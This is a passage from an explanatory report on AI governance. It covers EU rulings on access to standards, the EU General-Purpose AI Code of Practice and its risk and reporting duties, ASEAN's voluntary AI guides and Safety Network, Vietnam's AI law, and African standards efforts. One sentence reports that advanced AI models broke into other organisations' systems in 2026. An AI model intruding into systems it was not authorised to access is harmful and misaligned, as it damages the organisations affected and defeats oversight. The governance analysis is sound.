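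The ruling left copyright in place. CEN-CENELEC's *Copyright protection of Harmonized Standards not in question* (2024) welcomed the court's decision not to follow its Advocate General, who had proposed denying such standards copyright protection altogether. But Euronews' *Court ruling casts doubt on bloc's standards bodies funding* (2024) reported that the applicants' lawyers predicted a "full reset" of European standardisation because national bodies could no longer sell what the Commission had to give away. Standards bodies do rely on sales to pay for their work, as *Is it really all about the money?*, a journal article on the ruling, points out.

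So far the reset has been modest. The Commission lets people with an EU Login account read harmonised standards online, but its decision on a request for several standards shows a limit of this service (European Commission, 2025). It could not supply the full English text of one standard, on environmental labels, because it held only the English cover and foreword.

A further judgment, on 21 April 2026, concerned a Dutch foundation against youth smoking that wanted the authorities to check the emissions of filter cigarettes. The EU's tobacco directive limits these emissions and requires laboratories to measure them by ISO methods, which the EU had not published. The Court of Justice ruled that individuals must have free and effective access to those ISO standards and that the EU must bear the cost, according to IBF Solutions' *New ruling in the case of ‘Free access to harmonised standards’*.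 CEN and CENELEC welcomed this judgment too, arguing that it confirmed their access arrangements and their copyright.

ISO and IEC have gone to court over the same issue. After the 2024 ruling, the Commission granted requests for some of their standards, and on 6 December 2024 they brought an action against it in the General Court (Case T-631/24). According to the notice *Case T-631/24* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025), they argue that the Commission should have consulted them first, and that it failed to consider whether the public interest in harmonised standards extends to international ones and whether disclosure would harm international relations. The case appears to be pending. The tobacco judgment weakens any claim that international standards are exempt as a class, but it concerned methods that a directive made compulsory, so it may not decide the matter for voluntary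 standards.

The outcome could influence which AI standards Europe cites. CEN and CENELEC control the copyright of EN 18286, which is a European text, but the planned logging standard is a joint project with ISO and IEC. If citing a standard means making its text free, ISO and IEC may become reluctant to let Europe cite theirs. IBF Solutions describes the risk as a decoupling of European and international standardisation. That would push the committee further towards writing its own standards, and companies outside Europe would have more texts to compare.

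### Whether a cited standard is still voluntary

EN 18286 is formally voluntary. No provision of the AI Act requires anyone to follow it, and no authority can fine a company merely for choosing another method. *James Elliott* does not contradict this. A law can offer an option as well as impose a duty, so standards can be part of EU law without being binding, as critics of the ruling have argued they must be. A cited standard is part of EU law in the sense that it defines the option.

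The standard in the tobacco case is compulsory, because a laboratory that measures cigarette emissions for the purposes of the directive has to use the ISO method. The AI Act leaves a provider free to use a different method and defend it. This difference also matters to the open question in trade law of whether WTO judges might treat a European AI standard as mandatory. In the tuna dispute, sellers had no other lawful way to claim that their tuna was dolphin-safe. AI providers do have another way to reach the market, so the comparison supports treating the European standard as voluntary.

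People who call these standards binding in practice usually mean that departing from them is expensive. A company that does not follow the standard has to design its own method, explain why it is good enough and defend it to officials who will probably know EN 18286 better than any alternative. Notified bodies are also likely to assess companies against the standard. A large developer can afford to argue with them, and may prefer to if its existing system works well. For a firm of ten people, an independent solution may cost more than the product earns.

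How voluntary a standard is in practice depends on the type of system. A provider of hiring software assesses itself whether or not it uses EN 18286, so the standard mainly offers certainty about compliance. A provider of face recognition that does not use the future standards for Section 2 will still be able to sell its system lawfully, but only after a notified body, an outside assessor, approves it.

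The Commission can narrow this difference by using Article 43(6) to require outside assessment for the other listed high-risk uses, unless Parliament or the Council objects. If it did so for hiring software on the same terms as for biometric systems, companies that now ignore the standards with little consequence would have to follow them or pay a notified body for an assessment.

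## Codes of practice backed by law

EN 18286 and its companion drafts cover high-risk AI systems. The EU has no harmonised standard for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, on which companies build many other products. It relies on a voluntary code of practice. The code has less legal weight than a cited standard because it gives no presumption of conformity, but more than a pledge because the AI Act imposes duties covering the same subjects, which the European Commission can enforce with fines.

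### Who wrote the Code

The Commission's AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to draft the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. More than 1,000 stakeholders contributed, including model providers, academics and civil society organisations, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The experts published three drafts and delivered the final text on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the Act's deadline. Unlike a CEN committee, they did not need consensus or a vote, so they could keep a rule that many participants disliked.

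The Code has three chapters. The Transparency chapter includes a form on which providers document their models, and the Copyright chapter explains how to write a policy for complying with EU copyright law. Both apply to all providers of general-purpose models. The Safety and Security chapter applies only to providers of models with "systemic risk". Nannini and colleagues explain that the Act puts models in this group if their training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations or the Commission designates them. The drafters assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have such models, but warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years.

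### What the safety chapter asks of developers

The chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, contains ten commitments. A company developing a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws, for example, would first adopt a safety and security framework, a document describing how it will assess and reduce severe risks. The framework must address at least four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each, the company defines measurable levels of capability, including at least one that its model has not reached. One level for cyberattacks might be the ability to break into a small firm's network unaided.

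The company then tests the model with methods that bring out its full abilities and estimates the probability and severity of harm. Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to one already judged safe or the company has searched early and found no qualified evaluator. If the company finds the risks acceptable, with a margin for error, it may proceed. Otherwise it must add safeguards, restrict the model or hold it back, and then repeat the assessment.

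By the time of release, the company gives the AI Office a report with its test results and its reasons for going ahead. The company does not need the AI Office's approval to release. If the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, it can accept an interim report and wait up to 15 business days for the full one.

Under the Code, a company must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of learning that its model was involved, a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, a death within ten and other serious harm within 15. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the Code, so the five-day limit probably applied when their models broke into other organisations' systems in 2026. The Code does not require companies to publish these reports.

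The Code therefore partly fills the gap in international standards for frontier models. It specifies which dangers a developer must test for, but each company decides what result would stop a release. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes in *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* that the final text has less detail on risk frameworks than earlier drafts and relies more on general principles. The security rules also exempt any model that is less capable than one the public can download, so companies will have to protect fewer of their own models as downloadable ones improve.

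### Commitment 8: who is responsible for systemic risk

Commitment 8 requires a company to assign four responsibilities for systemic risk. The company can divide them to suit its structure, but the Code presumes that it has done enough if it adopts the arrangements in this table.

| Responsibility | Arrangement the Code accepts | Simpler version for smaller companies |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight of risk management | A committee of the supervisory board, or another suitable independent body | One member of the supervisory board |
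| Ownership of the risks | The executives who run research or products, with managers under them | No separate version |
| Support and monitoring | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run research or products | One executive with this task |
| Assurance that the process works | A head of internal audit or similar, with an audit function and outside help as appropriate | The supervisory board reviews the process periodically |

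Suppose tests suggest that the company's model may have reached the level for cyberattacks, but the head of research wants to release it before a competitor does. The head of research is responsible for managing the risk. The chief risk officer, who has no product to launch, checks the assessment. Internal audit examines whether both followed the framework and reports to the board, whose committee oversees the process. The Code does not give the risk officer a veto, so the chief executive could still release the model, but the company would have to explain the decision to the AI Office.

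The commitment also covers resources and culture. If the risk officer needs more computing power to repeat a test, the company's management bodies must ensure that the allocation is appropriate. Companies must also promote a "healthy risk culture". The Code's examples include surveying staff anonymously and not retaliating against employees who take well-founded concerns to the authorities.

On 28 October 2026, the EU's publications office released the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study of how to interpret Commitment 8. It focuses on the four responsibilities because they most need clarification, and it provides a checklist for companies. It also finds that the commitment reflects good practice in other safety-critical industries.

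### International pledges and company frameworks

Article 56 of the AI Act requires codes to take international approaches into account. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies went further than the G7's Hiroshima code by promising to publish frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists several such frameworks, including those of Amazon, Cohere, Naver of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates. Many of the companies the Code covers were therefore familiar with its central method, which links levels of capability to safeguards.

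The Code adds outside scrutiny to these promises. A company can normally rewrite its own framework whenever it likes, but a signatory must record what it changed and why, and give the AI Office the new version within five business days. Its reports to the Office must also be complete, except for redactions required by national security law.

The Code's rules on public disclosure are less strict. In its framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), OpenAI promises to publish the scope of testing, the results and its reasons for release when it makes a major deployment, with redactions where necessary. The Code requires only a public summary, and only as far as publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. A signatory might therefore satisfy the Code while publishing less than OpenAI has promised.

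The code allows for international standards, and signatories may be able to use them where their requirements overlap with its own. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, could help a company document roles, but it does not include methods for testing whether a model can assist a biological attack.

### Optional signature, compulsory duties

Article 53 of the Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document them, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 also requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Providers of models released under open-source licences are exempt from some Article 53 duties unless their models pose systemic risk. These duties apply whether or not a provider has signed the Code.

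Article 56 of the EU AI Act provides for codes of practice that show providers of general-purpose AI models how to meet their duties under the Act. On 1 August 2025, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, found the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice adequate, so signatories can use it to demonstrate compliance. They can still be found in breach, because adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance", according to the Code's objectives in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*.

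The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, states in a recital that codes have "limited legal effect" and do not grant a presumption of conformity. Some commentators have given the Code more legal weight. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), an article from March, maintained that compliance with it does create this presumption. The amendment also removed the Commission's power to give a code "general validity" across the EU, a power that might have made it hard for companies to use any other method. The Commission can still write common rules if it finds a code inadequate.

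A provider that doesn't sign the Code has to report its own measures to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy the Act. The European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025) suggests a "gap analysis" that compares those measures with the Code, and warns that non-signatories may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. The Commission concentrates on whether signatories keep their commitments. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* points out that the Commission can also take those commitments into account when it sets a fine. Breaking a commitment is not itself an offence, but the signatory will then need another way to show that it met the underlying duty.

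### Who signed and who refused

The first 26 companies to sign the EU's AI code included Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, including Anthropic. Companies may withdraw at any time, but the page gives no reason for the shorter list. Neither Alibaba nor DeepSeek, two leading Chinese developers, is on the list.

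Google signed but warned that the Act and the Code could slow AI development in Europe. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter because it considered the copyright rules an overreach and other parts harmful to innovation. It must therefore demonstrate compliance on transparency and copyright in another way.

Meta refused to sign any part of the Code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Commitment 8 partly supports this complaint because it refers to board committees and risk officers, which Article 55 does not mention. However, under Article 56, codes are expected to cover procedures for managing systemic risk, and it is hard to describe such procedures without specifying who carries them out.

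The EU has used the same approach for labelling AI-generated content. More than 180 organisations have signed a separate voluntary code, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The labelling duties come from the Act and also apply to companies that haven't signed.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for new general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Providers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply, according to Malta's data protection authority in *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (IDPC, 2025). The Commission can now demand documents, evaluate models, restrict their sale in the EU, and fine providers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

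The European Commission sent its first formal requests for information that August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set covered security, external evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission has not named the recipients, but its Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or joined informal talks with the AI Office.

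Public reports up to early December 2026 mention no breach findings or fines. Four months is a short time for an investigation, so their absence is weak evidence of how strict the Commission will be. Edwin Weijdema, an executive at the software company Veeam, expects more orders to correct problems than large fines in the first year. In Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), he argues that an order to stop using a system could hurt a company more than a fine.

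Engineers and contractors can also report model providers to the AI Office anonymously, and companies that build on a model can complain to the office about the model's developer. The office's general complaints tool does not cover the duties of model providers, so members of the public cannot use it to report a suspected breach of Article 55.

### Binding in practice, or a convenient route

The Code is arguably binding in practice because even companies that don't sign it are measured against it. A non-signatory that carries out the suggested gap analysis has to study the Code closely and justify each difference. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, describes the alternative to signing as complying with the Code's "three chapters another way". That is a stricter test than complying with the Act, whose wording is much more general. Muller and Teilhard De Chardin, in *GPAI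 Code of Practice*, call the Code the main way to demonstrate compliance and expect signatories to face fewer audits.

Meta's refusal to sign supports the view that the Code is optional in practice. A large company judged that it could do without the Code, and no public penalty has followed. The Code also accepts that other methods may achieve equal or better safety. If the AI Office approved such a method from Meta, the Code would seem to be a convenience for companies that want ready-made procedures. If the office rejected every method that differed from the Code, companies would in effect have to follow it, and a court might ask whether an optional text had become compulsory without a legislative vote.

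For now, the evidence suggests the Code constrains what companies document and disclose more than how safe their models must be. Even a non-signatory will find it hard to tell the AI Office that it has no framework or outside testing. But two signatories can set different levels of acceptable risk and both keep their commitments. The pressure on companies also depends on whether the AI Office has enough experts to challenge their reasoning. In 2025, the drafters urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 staff.

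### Developers' influence on the text

Critics object that the companies the Code regulates helped to write it. Model providers had dedicated workshops with the drafters, while most other participants met them in large plenary sessions. The Commission also needed companies to sign the Code, so providers could threaten not to sign if they disliked it.

*Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2502120009*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, objected to a draft's requirement to give outside evaluators "non-restrictive" access, computing budgets and engineering support. It also proposed that companies update their model reports only after major changes in risk. The final text still requires adequate access, time and computing power for evaluators, with exceptions for similar models and failed searches for evaluators. Companies must update reports on their most capable models every six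 months, unless the models are unchanged or another exception applies. The drafters therefore kept most of what the submission opposed but made it easier for companies to comply.

The usual reply is that developers know the technology and have to carry out the duties, much as the Commission argues in defence of CEN's committees. The argument is stronger for the Code, because independent experts had the final say on the wording, and the Commission and member states then checked it against the Act. But companies still have leverage because signing is optional. The AI Office plans to review the Code at least every two years and will invite companies to sign each new version, so companies can use that leverage again.

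## Regional guides and networks that create no legal duty

Signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is optional, but the AI Act imposes duties even on companies that don't sign. Regional bodies in Southeast Asia and Africa have published AI guides and strategies without a comparable law to enforce them. Companies that ignore ASEAN's guide on AI don't risk a fine or lose a certificate, and governments that ignore it don't have to explain to their neighbours why.

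ASEAN's Secretary-General, Kao (2026), in *Remarks at the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance*, called the guide a "baseline standard" for the region. A baseline is the minimum set of practices that a region expects, and its members can add to it. But nobody checks compliance with the guide, so it has an effect only where governments and companies choose to follow it.

### How ASEAN agrees on a text

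ASEAN's members, now 11 countries, decide by consensus, so each text has to be acceptable to all of them. CEN, by contrast, can outvote its members. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, observes that ASEAN's members have little in common politically or economically. Singapore has its own toolkit for testing AI systems, while Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar are at an early stage of developing and using AI. Laos might be unable to meet a binding rule strict enough to add much in Singapore. A voluntary text lets each country adopt the parts it can use.

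The guide grew out of ASEAN's digital plan for the years to 2025, which suggested a regional policy on AI governance and ethics. Singapore led the drafting and consulted the other members, partner governments and companies, according to *ASEAN Working Group on AI Governance (WG-AI)*, a page by IMDA, Singapore's regulator for media and digital industries. ASEAN's digital ministers launched the guide in Singapore on 2 February 2024. The next month, ASEAN set up a Working Group on AI Governance, as the guide had proposed, and in January 2025 ministers put the group in charge of all ASEAN's work on AI. The group writes frameworks, runs workshops and carries out joint studies. IMDA, which chairs it, lists no power to inspect companies or review national policies among the group's tasks.

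Consensus lets any member block a text, but the country that drafts it has the most influence over its contents. The guide's risk assessment template is adapted from one by Singapore's data protection regulator, and two of its six case studies come from Singaporean public bodies. Drawing on Singapore's work was a reasonable way to start, because Singapore had published the second edition of its own AI governance framework in January 2020. But a neighbour that follows the guide is also following much of Singapore's approach.

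### What the 2024 guide recommends

The *ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* (ASEAN, 2024) is for organisations that develop or use "traditional" AI, meaning systems that predict, classify or recommend but do not generate text or images. It covers commercial uses but not military ones. Its seven principles are transparency and explainability, fairness and equity, security and safety, human-centricity, privacy and data governance, accountability and integrity, and robustness and reliability.

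The more practical part covers a company's internal governance, day-to-day management of AI, communication with the public and the role of people in decisions. An employer that uses software to rank job applicants could have a recruiter make every decision ("human-in-the-loop"), have a recruiter supervise and step in when necessary ("human-over-the-loop"), or let the software reject people by itself ("human-out-of-the-loop"). The employer is supposed to assess the level of risk itself and choose accordingly.

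The template for that assessment is a list of questions with a blank column for answers. One question is whether the expected benefits of using the system responsibly outweigh the costs. The suggested practice next to it is to "consider whether to conduct a cost-benefit analysis", so an employer that considers an analysis and decides against it has followed the advice. The employer can also skip questions it finds irrelevant to its business. No auditor has to approve its answers, whereas a company that seeks an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate must satisfy one.

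The introduction to ASEAN's guide describes adoption as voluntary, and the conclusion recommends that member states, developers and deployers apply the provisions "on voluntary basis". The conclusion adds that nothing in the guide replaces or changes anyone's legal obligations or rights under a member state's laws. A rejected applicant therefore could not sue the employer simply for ignoring the guide.

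The drafters referred to UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI and the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines, and mentioned the OECD's AI Principles and Singapore's framework as earlier examples. None of these is a technical standard. ISO/IEC 42001 came out in December 2023, only a few weeks before the guide's launch. The guide does encourage organisations to use international standards in related fields, such as information security and software testing.

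The ASEAN guide builds on international frameworks much more loosely than a standards body does when it adopts an international standard and has to mark its changes. ASEAN restated ideas from several sources in its own words, so a company that already follows the OECD's principles has to compare the texts itself to see what the guide adds.

### The 2025 supplement on generative AI

The first guide described six risks of generative AI, such as deepfakes and invented facts, but left the response to a later document. ASEAN (2025) published that document, the *Expanded ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics – Generative AI*, on 17 January 2025. It is mainly for policymakers and makes recommendations in nine areas: accountability, data, development and deployment, incident reporting, testing, security, the origin of content, safety research, and AI for the public good.

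Much of the guide's advice is for ASEAN itself, under the heading "Areas for ASEAN to explore". ASEAN could share experience with bug bounties, which are payments to people who find and report security flaws. It could also bring together safety researchers and the national AI safety institutes that some countries have set up. The document contains fewer model rules for governments to copy than an official might expect from a guide.

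The supplement is more explicit than its predecessor about international standards. It says that ASEAN should align any guidelines on secure design with established frameworks from ISO, the OECD and the US standards agency NIST "where relevant", to lower costs for businesses, ease trade and reduce divergence between countries' rules. This is sensible, but ASEAN had not yet written those guidelines.

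The ASEAN supplement recommends that member states apply it "on a voluntary basis" and repeats that it changes no legal obligations. It also lets developers and deployers decide the details of what counts as an acceptable level of safety. The EU's Code of Practice gives developers of the most capable models a similar freedom, but they have to explain their choice to the AI Office. In ASEAN, developers don't have to explain their choice unless a national law requires it.

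The supplement leaves the risks of the most advanced models for future consideration, on the grounds that such models were not yet widespread in the region. That judgement now looks mistaken. Foreign companies build these models, but an attack that used one could hit a hospital in Manila as easily as a hospital in Paris.

Its case studies do address a more local problem. Leading models had learned mostly from English, so the Vietnamese company VinAI trained a model called PhoGPT on 102 billion words of Vietnamese text. PhoGPT scored better than many larger models on accuracy tests specific to Vietnam. A regional guide can usefully encourage such tests.

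### The AI Safety Network

ASEAN (2025) adopted the *Declaration on the Establishment of an ASEAN AI Safety Network* at a summit in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025. According to *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management*, an account by the civil-society project CADE, the network is voluntary and non-binding and respects national sovereignty. Its functions are to share knowledge, coordinate research and help members develop safeguards. Civil society groups, universities and companies can take part.

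The declaration left ministers to decide how the network would work and how to pay for it. Malaysia, which had proposed the network, was to bring them a formal plan. MyDIGITAL's *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network to Advance AI Safety* (2025), a Malaysian government statement, presented the declaration as one of the country's priorities for its year as ASEAN's chair. That December, US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Expected to Launch in 2026* (2025) gave 2026 as the likely launch year.

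In January 2026 the digital ministers endorsed the declaration in Hanoi. They also agreed to base the network's secretariat in Kuala Lumpur, according to The Star's *Asean AI safety network secretariat to be based in KL* (2026). Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, said the network would strengthen cooperation on training, regulatory preparedness and safeguards, Free Malaysia Today reported. ASEAN's *2026 Hanoi Digital Declaration* (2026) calls the network a "supporting mechanism" and places it below the working group, which Singapore chairs and which leads ASEAN's work on AI safety and policy.

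In July 2026, nine months after the summit, Kao said that the network "will be formally established within this year". It appears not to have formally launched by early December. So far there is a declaration, a ministerial endorsement and a choice of city. The plan for shared research and safeguards may still succeed, but it has no record yet to judge.

Malaysia has announced its own AI Safety Institute, which would test systems and attack them to find weaknesses, according to *Govt Launches AI Malaysia Berhad To Lead National AI Strategy, Replacing NAIO*. If the institute opens with enough staff, ASEAN's regional network will at least have a technical partner in the same country. Once the network itself has staff, it would be the natural place for technical work on the common standards that governments called for in the September 2026 declaration on frontier AI.

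### Vietnam's law and its neighbours' guidelines

While ASEAN was setting up the network, Vietnam became the first country in Southeast Asia with a comprehensive AI law, which took effect on 1 March 2026. Like the EU's AI Act, it sets stricter requirements for riskier systems, including documentation, testing, monitoring and human oversight. Two days before the law took effect, a US-based trade association whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google asked for an 18-month moratorium, according to *If AI Rules Must Wait, Southeast Asia Should Set the Terms* (Kashyap, 2026). Vietnam went ahead, although the law gives systems already in use extra time to comply. The government has since issued a decree on enforcement, according to *Vietnam seeks to build safe AI future with China, ASEAN* (VietnamPlus, 2026).

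The table compares Vietnam with three neighbours that Kashyap also describes.

| Country | Main AI-specific measure | Status in autumn 2026 | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | AI law covering all sectors | In force; existing systems have until March 2027, or September 2027 in healthcare, education and finance | Binds companies, including foreign providers of high-risk systems |
| Malaysia | AI Governance Bill | Due in parliament in early 2027 | None until parliament passes it |
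| Indonesia | Two presidential regulations, on an AI roadmap and AI ethics | Awaiting the president's signature in September | None until signed; the banking regulator has issued guidance |
| Singapore | Good practices for banks that use AI | Published after a 2024 review | Not binding, but supervisors can take them into account |

Suppose a Californian company sells a model for scoring loan applications to banks in Hanoi, Kuala Lumpur and Singapore. If the system counts as high-risk in Vietnam, the company must keep a contact point there. If Vietnam also requires certification before use, the company needs a local office or an authorised representative. In Singapore, the central bank would deal with the bank that bought the model. It can't fine a bank for not following the good practices, but it can judge the bank riskier and inspect it more closely. In Malaysia, only the ordinary laws on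 banking, consumers and personal data would apply for now. The company could follow the ASEAN guide in all three countries and still not know whether it had met the Vietnamese rules.

Vietnam's law doesn't contradict the guide, because ASEAN wrote that the guide would not replace or override existing or future laws. But the law, the region's first comprehensive one, has more in common with the EU's approach than with the guide's voluntary questions, and foreign companies now have a stronger reason to study Vietnam's rules than ASEAN's.

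Kashyap argues that countries without an AI law need not wait for one. Regulators could already require a bank or hospital to obtain the supplier's test results, test the model on local data and take responsibility if the model fails. The bank or hospital's contract could require the supplier to give notice of updates, report incidents by a deadline and cooperate with inspections. This approach has an advantage over a regional guide, because a regulator in Jakarta can enforce requirements on an Indonesian bank much more easily than on a developer in California. One drawback, which Kashyap partly concedes, is that a small hospital whose supplier refuses to disclose its tests has to do more testing itself or give up the system.

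### The banks' search for a common baseline

The ASEAN Banking Council, which brings together the national banking associations, met in Makati City in the Philippines on 13 and 14 November 2026. It decided to develop a regional baseline for AI governance because differences between national rules could make it harder for banks to use the same AI across borders, according to Daily Tribune's *ASEAN banks map regional AI governance framework*.

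So far the council has only endorsed the project's next phase, which will produce a roadmap of the tasks, their order and who is responsible for each, in line with the work of ASEAN's working group. The council's next meeting is tentatively set for November 2027 in Singapore, two months after Vietnam's grace period for existing financial systems ends. Banks with AI systems in Vietnam will therefore probably have to comply with its rules before a regional baseline is ready.

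The decision suggests that banks did not find the ASEAN guides specific enough to serve as their common baseline. An industry text could be more precise, for example by listing the records a bank should keep when a supplier changes a model. But banking associations can't change national law, so a bank in Hanoi would have to meet the Vietnamese requirements even if the baseline were less strict. The baseline will therefore save banks work only if regulators accept the same tests and documents as evidence.

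ASEAN's leaders kept to the voluntary approach in a declaration on AI for small businesses, which they adopted in Manila on 15 November. According to Asianet Newsable's *ASEAN Leaders Back New AI Declaration to Boost MSME Digital Growth*, it encourages members to strengthen voluntary frameworks in line with their own laws and to adopt recognised international AI standards. The leaders could have made a binding agreement instead, as ASEAN's new pact on the digital economy shows.

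### Africa's strategy, framework and standards centre

The African Union has a similar text for a much larger and more varied group of countries. Its Executive Council, made up of the member states' ministers, endorsed the Continental AI Strategy in July 2024. The strategy runs to 2030 and encourages governments to write national AI strategies, train people and adopt rules on AI's risks. It gives at least as much attention to development, in fields such as farming and health, as to safety. Unlike a treaty, it needs no ratification, and governments have no legal duty to follow it.

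A smaller group of six francophone West African countries has tried to go further by adopting a shared framework for AI governance. Niyel, the advocacy organisation that led the initiative, announced the framework on 6 July 2026 alongside the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to Whitehead (2026), in *Six Francophone West African Countries Adopt Shared AI Governance Framework*. An advocacy group can write a text and persuade officials to support it, but it can't bind or supervise a state. The framework's force will depend on whether each government turns it into a law, a decree or at least ministry instructions, and there is no sign yet that any has.

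The most recent initiative is the AI Safety and Standards Centre of Excellence, which the Eswatini Standards Authority and its partner AICE Africa launched in Mbabane on 27 October 2026. Its stated purpose is to build Africa's capacity to assess, govern and certify AI systems. The allAfrica report makes it fairly clear what the partners have started and what they hope to do.

| Part of the centre | Status |
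|---|---|
| Partnership between the standards authority and AICE Africa | Launched |
| Changes to the authority's own operations | First task |
| Software platform for standards, certification and inspection work | In development |
| Training for standards officers, auditors and regulators | Planned |
| Laboratory to test AI systems | Proposed |
| Certification services | Under consideration |
| Regional summit on AI safety and standards | Planned for July 2027 |

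The partners reportedly also plan a baseline report for Africa. It could be useful if it showed which countries can already test AI systems and which depend entirely on foreign assessors.

The centre intends to draw on ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 23894, but neither gives its laboratory a test for whether a medical chatbot answers safely in siSwati. The centre would have to write that test itself, and says it wants to take account of African languages, data and infrastructure. It could begin certifying companies against ISO/IEC 42001 sooner, although the partners accept that any certification service would first need proven assessment methods, qualified staff and accreditation.

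Unlike the African Union's strategy, the centre is meant to supply the people and equipment without which regional texts have little effect. It is one small country's project. Other African standards bodies may send staff to its courses, but nothing obliges them to accept its assessments.

### The case for voluntary texts

The best reason to keep regional texts voluntary is that countries differ in their capacity to enforce them. Enforcing a law like Vietnam's takes inspectors who can read technical documentation and question a foreign supplier. The Lowy Institute notes that a voluntary approach lets less prepared countries catch up without the burden of premature regulation. If ASEAN had made its guide binding in 2024, the result would probably have been a weaker text or unenforced law in several countries. Poorly enforced law can also do harm, because honest companies pay to comply while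 others ignore it.

Guides are also faster to produce. ASEAN added its supplement on generative AI less than a year after launching the first guide, whereas the EU's first AI standard took more than three years to get from the Commission's request to citation. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the EU, because recommending that governments explore incident reporting takes less time than agreeing requirements that an auditor can check. The safety network, which needs money and staff, has moved much more slowly than the guides.

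Governments also want to protect their sovereignty, though from different threats. At the November summit, Thailand's prime minister, Anutin Charnvirakul, proposed an ASEAN AI strategy that would put regional interests first without choosing sides between superpowers, according to Thai PBS World's *PM presents Thailand’s vision for ASEAN*. A voluntary text suits this aim because it leaves each country free to work with Washington, Brussels or Beijing. Vietnam already does so. It has a European-style law, and in July it signed the agreement to set up the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, which China proposed.

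Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, was more worried about companies. He said in Manila that global technology corporations must not dictate how AI is developed and governed (The Star, *Stronger AI safeguards needed*, 2026). A voluntary guide gives little protection against that, because a corporation can ignore it. Smaller countries would have more bargaining power if they demanded the same documents from a developer together, but each would first have to give up some freedom to set its own rules. A country that keeps that freedom to protect its sovereignty from its neighbours can end up with less control in its dealings with a large company.

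The partners in Eswatini treat sovereignty as a question of competence. AICE Africa's chief executive, John Kamara, argues that countries need institutions able to evaluate the systems they depend on. According to Omelo, in *Africa seeks control of AI safety as Eswatini launches standards centre*, the centre is meant to reduce dependence on external assessments. This kind of sovereignty can exist under voluntary or binding rules, and a country probably needs it before binding rules are worth having.

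### The case against, and the evidence of influence

The main objection to voluntary texts is that nobody finds out whether they work. ASEAN's guides don't require members to report which recommendations they have adopted, and no body publishes a comparison. The 2024 guide proposed a collection of case studies, but companies volunteer for those, and one that had tried the guide and abandoned it would be unlikely to do so. Members also face no consequences for ignoring the recommendations and get little reward for adopting many of them.

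The Lowy Institute warns that without follow-through ASEAN's approach could "slip into insignificance" as members turn to European, American or Chinese models. It recommends a regional review mechanism, national AI offices, and technical and financial help for the countries furthest behind. In a modest version of the review, each government could report once a year on how its rules match the guide, and the working group could publish the answers. Companies would learn where the rules differ, and governments would keep control of their laws. Starting even this review would require all 11 members to agree, including those with the least to report.

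When the guide came out, the US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN Releases Regional Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* suggested that the guide's effectiveness would depend on how closely members referred to it in their national strategies. There is still no clear evidence that any member has copied it into national rules. The closest evidence is a remark by Vietnam's deputy science minister, Hoang Minh, who told a China–ASEAN meeting in September 2026 that the guides were "useful references" for making different approaches compatible, VietnamPlus reported. Vietnam's law was already in force by then, and he did not say its drafters had used the guides. The leaders' declaration on small businesses also names both guides, but it is another voluntary ASEAN text.

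Singapore's policies resemble the ASEAN guide only because ASEAN took so much of the guide from them.

The guides may have had less visible effects. Officials from every member worked on the texts together, and they may now use the same terms and know whom to call when a system fails in two countries at once. Some may also have relied on the guide without citing it. Malaysia's bill and Indonesia's regulation on AI ethics will give better evidence of the guide's influence, because both governments helped write it before drafting their own rules. If the Malaysian bill used the guide's seven principles or its three levels of human involvement, a company that had followed the guide voluntarily would have a head start in Malaysia, but if the bill followed the EU's categories, as Vietnam's law does, the company would have to start over.

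## Regional treaties and the duties they place on states

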